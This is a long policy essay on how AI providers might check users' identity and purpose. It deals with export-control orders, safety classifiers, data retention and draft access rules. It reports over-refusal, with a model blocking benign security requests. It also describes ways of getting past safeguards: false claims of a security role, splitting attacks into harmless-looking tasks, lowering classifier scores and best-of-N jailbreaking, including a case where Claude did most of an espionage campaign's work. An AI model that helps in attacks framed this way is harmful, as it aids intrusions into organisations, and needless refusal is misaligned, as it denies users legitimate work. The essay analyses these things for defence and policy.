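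Sometimes even the user doesn't know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had told a provider that the work was defensive, they would have been sincere but mistaken.

A provider has three kinds of evidence about purpose.

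| Evidence | Example | When the provider has it | What it takes to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "I'm testing this site for a client" | With the request | One sentence |
| Content | A request to lock a company's files and draft a ransom note | With the request | Rewording the task or splitting it up |
| Pattern of use | Break-in attempts against thirty unrelated companies | After many requests | Behaving like an honest user for a long time, or using many accounts |

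### What changes when a user claims a role

Models respond to users' unverified claims about themselves. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compared models' answers to the same criminal tasks under openly malicious and benign wording. The largest difference was for identity theft, which involved the most technical prompts. With benign wording, the average score for how usable the answers were rose from 1.17 to 1.89, and the score for how much information they gave rose from 1.25 to 2.39. The lower scores represent almost complete refusal. All the scores were fairly low, but models helped more when a request looked like legitimate security research.

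*SciIntBench* (2026) found a similar effect with requests that break the norms of honest research. On average, models refused 79.4% of the most openly worded requests and 28.3% of the most disguised ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate changed relatively little, while GPT-4o's fell substantially. Among the most open requests, models refused naive or misguided users more often (90.5%) than users who declared their misconduct (76.2%), which is hard to justify under any access policy.

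Claiming a role can also make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models that organisations can run on their own computers, adding a claim that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Refusals rose significantly in Llama, Gemma and Apertus, and on average the court claim caused more refusals than the lawyer claim. Gemma and Apertus refused requests with these polite claims more often than requests that explicitly tried to override their safety training. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of 1,000 requests without any claim, and adding one barely changed its refusal rate.

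The three studies used different models and subjects, so their figures aren't comparable. But in all of them, the wording changed the answer without giving the model any real evidence about the user. One of those small models might give a court clerk less help if the clerk mentions the court. A fraudster might get more help from another model by mentioning security research.

### Fable 5's classifiers

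Anthropic relies on both Fable 5's own judgement and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers during a conversation and can block them. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four classes of request.

| Class | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
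| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

For the second class, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only text can't verify either, so it has to block honest testers along with attackers.

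The large fraction of blocked requests in the third class is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and clearly harmful requests normally score 80 or more. If Anthropic blocked only requests that scored 80 or more, a harmful request that the classifier misjudged at 65 would get through. If it blocks everything above 50 instead, it catches that request but also blocks every harmless one that scores between 50 and 80.

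The margin also limits what users can gain by tricking the classifier. If a trick lowers any score by 20 points, a fairly innocent request scoring 60 drops to 40 and gets an answer, but a dangerous one scoring 85 drops to 65 and stays blocked. A trick that lowers scores further could still get the dangerous request through.

Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher among people who work in security, since most users rarely ask about it. SC Media quoted IBM's Valentina Palmiotti, who said Fable rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so by its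 own standard the safeguards should not have triggered in his example.

The bypass that led to the June 2026 export order was a request for ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic says it fell within the safety margin. The company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of that increase, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies it.

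The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't predict how the classifier will perform against a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such tricks. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. This makes mistakes less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. A company can also reduce its safety margins as it learns more. Anthropic, for example, has since changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless questions.

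### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests about security, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
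| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, about 0.9%. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 841 hours to check them all, and would spend almost all of that time on innocent people's conversations. If the classifier made a tenth as many false alarms, more than nine in ten of its alarms would still be false.

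An alarm this weak may justify withholding one answer or passing the request to a weaker model, but not banning an account, let alone reporting someone to the police.

Several requests from the same user can provide much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a million users each send three requests, and 100 of them are malicious. If the classifier's errors are independent, it would flag all three requests from about 86 malicious users (100 × 0.95³) and about one harmless user (999,900 × 0.01³). Nearly 99% of the users with three flags would be malicious.

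In practice, the classifier tends to make the same mistake about the same person, so its errors aren't independent. Suppose the harmless users include 1,000 professional security testers, and the classifier flags 90% of their requests because their work looks like an attack. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 1%, but 729 testers (1,000 × 0.9³) also get three flags. Most users with three flags are then security testers, and only about one in ten is malicious.

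The provider therefore needs a signal that separates testers from attackers. Suppose 60% of the attackers with three flags, but only 2% of the testers with three flags, tried to break into more than ten unrelated organisations in a week. If the provider also required this behaviour before raising an alarm, it would catch about 51 attackers and 15 testers, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be right. It would miss the other 35 attackers with three flags, who targeted fewer organisations.

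Comparing requests also helps against repeated attempts. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* calls best-of-N jailbreaking. If each variation had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. But the classifier would flag about 95 of them, and a provider that kept records would notice that they all came from one account.

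### Two false claims of a legitimate role

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while the operators chose targets and approved the main steps.

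According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its busiest, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Speed alone would be weak evidence of bad intent, since honest testers automate their work too. But the group was also attacking several organisations at once and using Claude to sort stolen data by intelligence value, which a tester would have little reason to do with a client's files.

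Anthropic detected the operation late, after the group had targeted about 30 organisations, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It didn't publish the date of the first request, so the full delay is unknown. Checking the operators' identities might have exposed their false claims about their employers sooner, but only if the operators had not used real testers' names.

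In the second case, Anthropic describes a user in China who claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. The user had Claude help with software for an anti-torpedo system and draft a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic investigated and concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and wanted to win approval for a system for the Chinese navy. The documents were in Chinese, and one was a specification for a Chinese manufacturer to approve, which did not fit well with the claimed role.

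Anthropic found the user during an internal search for suspected weapons work, after the proposal had been through many drafts. It doesn't say how long detection took, and it couldn't attribute the work to a particular organisation. The claimed role shouldn't have mattered, because Anthropic's rules prohibit weapons development for American manufacturers as well as Chinese ones.

Neither case shows how often false claims succeed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count excludes users who escaped detection.

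### The privacy cost of looking for patterns

To compare requests, a provider has to store them. Some businesses had arranged for "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. OpenAI keeps API monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content.

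There is evidence that people use zero retention to avoid detection. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models from countries where Claude isn't available. Anthropic says the platform hid the content of the researchers' requests by using a service with zero retention. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners that stored nothing.

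However, many businesses have good reasons to stop a provider from keeping their text. Law firms handle privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies receive confidential safety reports. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations retained under the June policy. Anthropic allows a small group of approved reviewers to open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and records each access in a log they can't alter. These controls reduce the risk of casual snooping. But if flags are as unreliable as in the example above, more than 99% of the conversations reviewers open will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

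Both companies have designed ways to look for patterns without their staff reading the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses them and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until this system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable models in their internal applications with zero retention.

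Sending warnings to the customer should work well when a thief is using the customer's stolen key, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, since the state-linked group, for example, would have received the warnings itself if it had used such a system. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company would handle that case.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing deals with this problem more directly. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use that to decide whether to act against the account. But it would be deciding without seeing the conversation, so an honest customer might have to share confidential text to get a mistake corrected.

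In both systems, software must still read the text, even if no employee does. A customer has to trust the companies about what that software looks for and reports.

In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) objects to AI companies checking identity at sign-up and then monitoring what users do. She cites an attack on South Korean banks in which the security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker's files because he had left his folders open on the internet, and she argues that an identity register would not have done better. The case is a better argument against identity checks than against monitoring, because the open folders included the attacker's AI chat histories. He had used Claude Code for part of the campaign, so a provider with stored conversations might have had similar evidence earlier. According to CrowdStrike, he had also asked an assistant for a CV presenting him as a security researcher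 and including what the attacks had achieved.

### Judging the act instead of the person

A provider can avoid some of these problems by deciding what it will help with regardless of who asks. Anthropic's prohibited class works this way, so a qualified tester and a thief should both get a refusal if they ask for ransomware. The provider can apply such a rule when a request arrives without checking the user's identity or employment, and users gain nothing by lying about their jobs.

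The rule still restricts honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading security software, to test their own defences. It prohibits these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders. Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts also remains a problem, because the provider can't refuse an act it doesn't recognise.

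The danger of an act can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Tricking a model into finding it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would give an attacker nothing new. Anthropic therefore tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, rather than try to block all searches for flaws. This means it has to keep checking what its competitors' models can do.

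Judging the act is least useful in advanced biology, where the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes two toxin projects that its classifier did little to impede, because the classifier was built to stop novices from making known weapons. The researchers were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. It concluded that a classifier in such fields "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only vetted users should have the most advanced biological capabilities. Vetting gives the provider an institution to question and some idea of what work to expect, though it doesn't reveal intent either.

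Penetration testing is legitimate if the system's owner has agreed to it, so proof of control over the system would be more useful to a provider than proof of the tester's profession. Owners can sometimes supply that proof. Companies that issue website certificates already ask applicants to place a code on their site, and an AI provider could do the same before helping to test a site, then limit its help to that site. This wouldn't cover every system, and a customer could still use what they learned on another site. An intruder who already controlled the site could also place the code, but would have less need of help getting in.

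## Writing access rules that a provider can carry out

Any check on users will sometimes be wrong, so whoever writes an access rule has to decide what happens to a provider that took care and still admitted the wrong person. Lawmakers have settled this differently for banks, sanctions, exports and pornography sites.

### Who pays for an honest mistake

American banks have the most lenient standard, the "reasonable belief" about a customer's identity described earlier. *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) lets a bank finish its checks within a reasonable time after opening an account, but the bank must decide in advance what the customer can do with the account meanwhile and when to close it if the checks fail. The FDIC's examination manual says that minor weaknesses and technical violations alone do not make a bank's programme inadequate. A careful bank that loses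 money to a fraudster will not usually owe a penalty. Much of the harm falls on people whose identities the fraudster used and on honest applicants whose papers the bank could not verify.

OFAC applies strict liability in civil cases under US sanctions, so it can penalise a company that "did not know or have reason to know" that a transaction was illegal. It starts its penalty calculation at half the transaction's value if the case is not egregious and the company reported itself, and at the legal maximum if the case is egregious and the company did not. Companies often respond by turning away doubtful customers, including honest people with some connection to a sanctioned country.

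For some transactions, export control has a gentler standard, and a company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. The definition, quoted on NYU's compliance blog, includes "awareness of a high probability" and allows officials to infer that awareness from "conscious disregard" of known facts. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter who notices one has to ask questions, and must not avoid learning awkward facts. Without a red flag, the exporter can generally believe what the customer says, and if the customer has lied convincingly, the exporter is not liable and the public bears the risk.

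Many other exports need a licence regardless of what the exporter knows. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose civil penalties for such exports without proving knowledge. Lutnick's June 12 letter required a licence for every foreign person, so taking care would probably have reduced Anthropic's civil penalty but not prevented a violation.

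A rough calculation shows why this standard favours a shutdown. Suppose a subscriber pays $240 a year, and each foreign person whom the company wrongly serves costs it $300,000, the basic civil maximum in the export statute before adjustment for inflation. If p is the chance that a particular subscriber is a foreign person, serving them pays only if:

240 × (1 − p) > 300,000 × p

The chance that a subscriber is a foreign person must be below about 0.08%, so the company has to be more than 99.9% sure of each subscriber. If it expects the government to catch and fine one mistake in a hundred, the limit rises to about 7.4%. If one subscriber in twenty were a foreign person, the company would then make more money by serving everyone without checks, assuming it faced no criminal penalties. The same rule can therefore lead the company to shut down its service or to skip checks entirely, depending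 on how likely a fine is.

Britain's Online Safety Act sets a standard for the age-check method, not for each result. Pornography sites must use age checks that are "highly effective at correctly determining" whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the regulator, considers whether a method is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It has not set a minimum accuracy, though it has ruled out asking users to tick a box. A site with a sound method does not break the law just because a 17-year-old gets in with her sister's passport. Adults lose access when they are wrongly refused, and the site can't be sure that its method is good enough until Ofcom has examined it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

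### The customer lists of June 2026

On June 26, 2026, the government avoided these problems by naming the permitted customers. Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved US organisations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI agreed to limit the release at the administration's request.

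A provider can apply such a list almost at once. It already matches every key to an organisation, so it only needs to mark the approved accounts and refuse all others access to the restricted model. With 20 customers, its staff can call each one to confirm its account. The provider doesn't have to learn anyone's nationality, because Lutnick's second letter covered the approved organisations' foreign employees. The German engineer in San Francisco would have had access if her employer was on the list, while an American at an unlisted firm would not. Someone using an approved organisation's stolen key or shared login would still get access.

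The officials who compile the list must then make the difficult judgement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that they were "deciding company by company" with no law, process or oversight. OpenAI did not name the approved customers, so a rejected competitor could not compare its case with theirs. Large organisations with contacts in Washington presumably had the best chance of being considered.

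Lists also grow slowly. If reviewing an organisation took four hours and 10,000 applied, officials would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working for a year. A list could not have restored access to Fable 5 for hundreds of millions of people, so for several days in June the public could not use it, while selected organisations could use the model with fewer safeguards.

Political favour is an obvious risk, although nobody has shown that it influenced either list. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing the government over a Pentagon decision to label it a security risk. Rozenshtein noted in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later makes hostility to Anthropic alone a less convincing explanation, but it also gave officials influence over a second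 company's sales.

The best argument for a list is that it lets some defenders start work while the government assesses a new model. Officials may also know things about a customer that they can't share with the provider. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it should not become "the long-term default". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process less than optimal.

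The government continued to influence who got access after the first lists. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating who could join Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent programme. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. By October, Anthropic's published rules mentioned government review only for Specialized Access. A list would be easier to defend if the government published its criteria, made decisions by a deadline, gave reasons for refusals and let the list expire unless renewed.

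### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has not decided whether the government may control remote use of a model. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill there in August. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

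U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, in the version that passed the House, would give BIS a new power to control a foreign person's access over a network to an item in another place, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the item's use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. To use this power, BIS would have to issue a rule or send a letter. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval.

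The definition includes access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence normally means a failure to take reasonable care, which would suit a provider better than strict liability. But the phrase describes the foreign person's access, not the provider's conduct, so a court might have to decide whose negligence counts. The bill leaves the standard for criminal guilt unchanged.

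If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would have had a much stronger claim to authority, but Anthropic still could not have identified its foreign users. The bill does not specify how a provider should recognise a foreign person or how much error BIS should tolerate. It would cover the engineer in San Francisco and the student in Boston if they connected to a data centre elsewhere, but not the American tourist in Berlin.

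Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced on June 26, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider can do this without knowing every user's nationality, because it reports only the misuse it suspects.

### What the drafter has to decide

A drafter first has to choose whether a rule will name a status, such as being a "foreign person", or a fact that the provider can observe, such as the country where a named database places the connection. A provider can prove that it followed the database rule, even if a user disguised their connection. But if the rule names only the observable fact, a user who disguises their connection has not broken it. The drafter can avoid this by forbidding people with the status to use the model and requiring the provider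 to check only the observable fact.

The rule also has to state how old the evidence may be. A provider could check immigration status when an account opens and again every year, but it needs to check a user's location at each request. If a user has access to dangerous capabilities because of their job, the employer should report their departure the same day.

Providers need time to build the checks. The June order took effect immediately, but in November BIS gave data centres 90 days to get licences if they were already providing significant computing power to companies covered by its new rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). That rule also depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. If the danger is too great to wait 90 days, the government can block the risky capability immediately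 and leave ordinary use open.

An error tolerance should limit both false acceptance and false rejection, so that a provider can't comply by refusing everybody. An independent auditor could measure false acceptance by recruiting ineligible testers. These would have to include people with borrowed documents and disguised connections, since a check that stops only careless applicants could otherwise score well. If a check let through 5% or more of the ineligible testers, it would have less than a 5% chance of stopping 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). The auditor could measure false rejection in the same way with eligible testers.

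Employers and intermediaries often know facts about users that the provider doesn't, so access rules should hold them responsible for what they report. A bank may rely on another financial institution's identity checks only if doing so is reasonable, the other institution is regulated, and a contract requires that institution to certify its compliance every year. Most employers have no regulator for this purpose, so an AI rule would need to name one.

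The drafter should also decide what happens when the facts stay unknown. BIS's export rule on companies' affiliates, which it suspended for a year in November 2025, requires an exporter that knows a sanctioned company owns part of its customer to establish the size of the share or apply for a licence. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* describes that knowledge as a red flag. Under a similar rule, a provider dealing with Tallow, whose owners are in Dublin, Singapore and Shanghai, would at least know what to do if the documents didn't establish the ownership.

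A safe harbour protects a provider from penalties if it has taken specified steps. BIS proposed one for exporters in 2004, along with a change to the knowledge test that would have included what a "reasonable person" would conclude. Exporters still work under the older wording of the test. The steps in a safe harbour can become outdated as new kinds of forgery appear, and a provider that has completed them has little reason to respond. The government could review the steps every year and withdraw protection from a provider that ignores clear warning signs.

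Record-keeping rules can also expose users' personal data. US banks must keep identifying details for five years after an account closes. They must record an identity document's type, number, place of issue and dates, but this rule does not require them to keep a copy. An AI provider could keep even less, as Anthropic does for age checks. However, a rule for AI providers might let them hold a small random sample of images for a month, under strict access controls, for an auditor to examine.

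Finally, an applicant whom the provider wrongly refuses needs to be able to appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rule should set a deadline and require a reason specific enough for the applicant to answer. If the government compiled the list, the appeal has to go to the government, since the provider cannot change it.

### Two new drafts of the June 12 order

A strict draft would keep Lutnick's excluded group and make the checks as strong as possible. Its terms might be these.

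1. Only US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they are.
2. Anthropic must examine a document from a published list, read its chip if it has one, and compare the holder with a live selfie. It must repeat the check every year.
3. Each user signs in with a personal hardware key, and every request must be traceable to one checked user. An automated agent runs under the name of one such person.
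4. Employers may check their own staff, but they answer to BIS for false statements.
5. The models stay closed to each user until that user passes.
6. Every wrongful admission is a violation, however careful Anthropic was.
7. Anthropic deletes images after 30 days and reviews appeals within ten.

The tolerant draft would address Lutnick's stated worry about military-intelligence users in countries of concern and drop the bar on all other foreign users.

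1. Anthropic must refuse organisations headquartered in, or majority-owned from, a published list of countries. It must also refuse connections that appear to come from those countries, and any organisation that BIS names.
2. Penetration testing and exploit development require a check of the person, the organisation and the work. Anthropic need not ask about nationality.
3. Anthropic has 30 days to apply the country blocks and 90 to build the further check. The restricted capabilities stay off until it is ready.
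4. Business customers must record which employee sent each request and certify their records every year. Intermediaries must pass on their customers' statements unchanged.
5. Anthropic complies if fewer than 5% of an auditor's ineligible testers get through and fewer than 2% of the eligible ones remain refused after appeal. It loses this protection if it ignores a red flag.
6. Anthropic deletes images after seven days, apart from a small audit sample, and decides appeals within five working days. Applicants keep ordinary access meanwhile.
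7. Anyone who lies to get restricted access, or obtains access for an organisation that BIS has named, commits a violation.

| Person | Strict draft | Tolerant draft |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen visiting Berlin | Admitted with a passport | Admitted |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | Admitted with a green card | Admitted |
| German engineer in San Francisco | Refused, if her employer reports correctly | Admitted |
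| Brazilian student in Boston | Refused | Admitted |
| Nurse in Toronto | Refused | Admitted |
| US citizen who has lost her papers | Wrongly refused until she replaces them | Admitted to ordinary use |
| Harmless student in a listed country | Refused | Refused |
| Intelligence officer using a paid American's account | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly admitted |
| Intelligence officer behind a Singapore front company | Refused | Wrongly admitted to ordinary use, perhaps also to restricted work |

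The strict draft would work better against the Singapore company, because the officer would have to find an American willing to help. Suppose a million people in the United States apply, and 5% of them are foreign persons. If the check wrongly admits 2% of the foreign persons and, after retries, wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else, Anthropic would admit 1,000 foreign persons and turn away 9,500 eligible people. At $300,000 for each wrongful admission, it could face a cost of $300 million, so it might still decide to keep the models switched off. The terms would be more practical for a few hundred users of an unusually dangerous model, whose employers could check them much as defence contractors check their staff.

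The tolerant draft would require far fewer documents. If one applicant in a hundred wanted restricted capabilities, Anthropic would check 10,000 people instead of a million. The draft would also let many foreign users ask about cybersecurity, and some might use a new bypass to get a dangerous answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the classifiers work, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

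Neither draft would stop a determined group from paying an eligible person to ask the model its questions and pass on the answers. The group could also buy a real company with a good record, or use another provider's model.

The terms on which Lutnick lifted the order were closer to the tolerant draft than to his original letter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. A company can do all of this without knowing anyone's nationality. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

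### The case for rules that cannot be fully enforced

Many useful laws depend on people obeying rules that nobody can check in advance. A stock exchange can't tell which orders come from people with inside information, but the ban on insider trading still deters executives who could lose their careers and go to prison. A bar on foreign military users could similarly deter a routing service, a subsidiary or an American asked to rent out an account, even if the provider never detected them. If middlemen risked prosecution, some would stop supplying access and others would charge more for it.

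A ban also lets prosecutors show that someone lied about working for a named military institute, which is usually easier than showing that they planned a particular attack. Export law already covers people who cause or aid a violation, under the rules in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, so a court could punish the helper even if the foreign officer stayed out of reach. Without a ban, the organisations it excludes could buy access openly, with large contracts and technical support.

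But the officer in a foreign capital, who worried Lutnick most, has little to fear from an American court. The nurse in Toronto would probably obey, but keeping her out achieves nothing. If thousands of people break a rule and the government can prosecute only a few, officials gain wide discretion over whom to charge, which again raises the worry about political favour. A provider that is liable for every mistake will refuse honest users long before any prosecutor becomes involved.

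The argument from deterrence is persuasive when applied to people who know the truth about themselves, including the middleman who rents out an account and the employer who signs a false statement, but much weaker when applied to a provider they have deceived. The law can forbid foreign military users and their helpers from using a model, whether or not anyone can detect them, and still require the provider only to make specified checks and act on what it learns. A prosecutor could then charge an American who rented out an account without having to penalise Anthropic for believing them.
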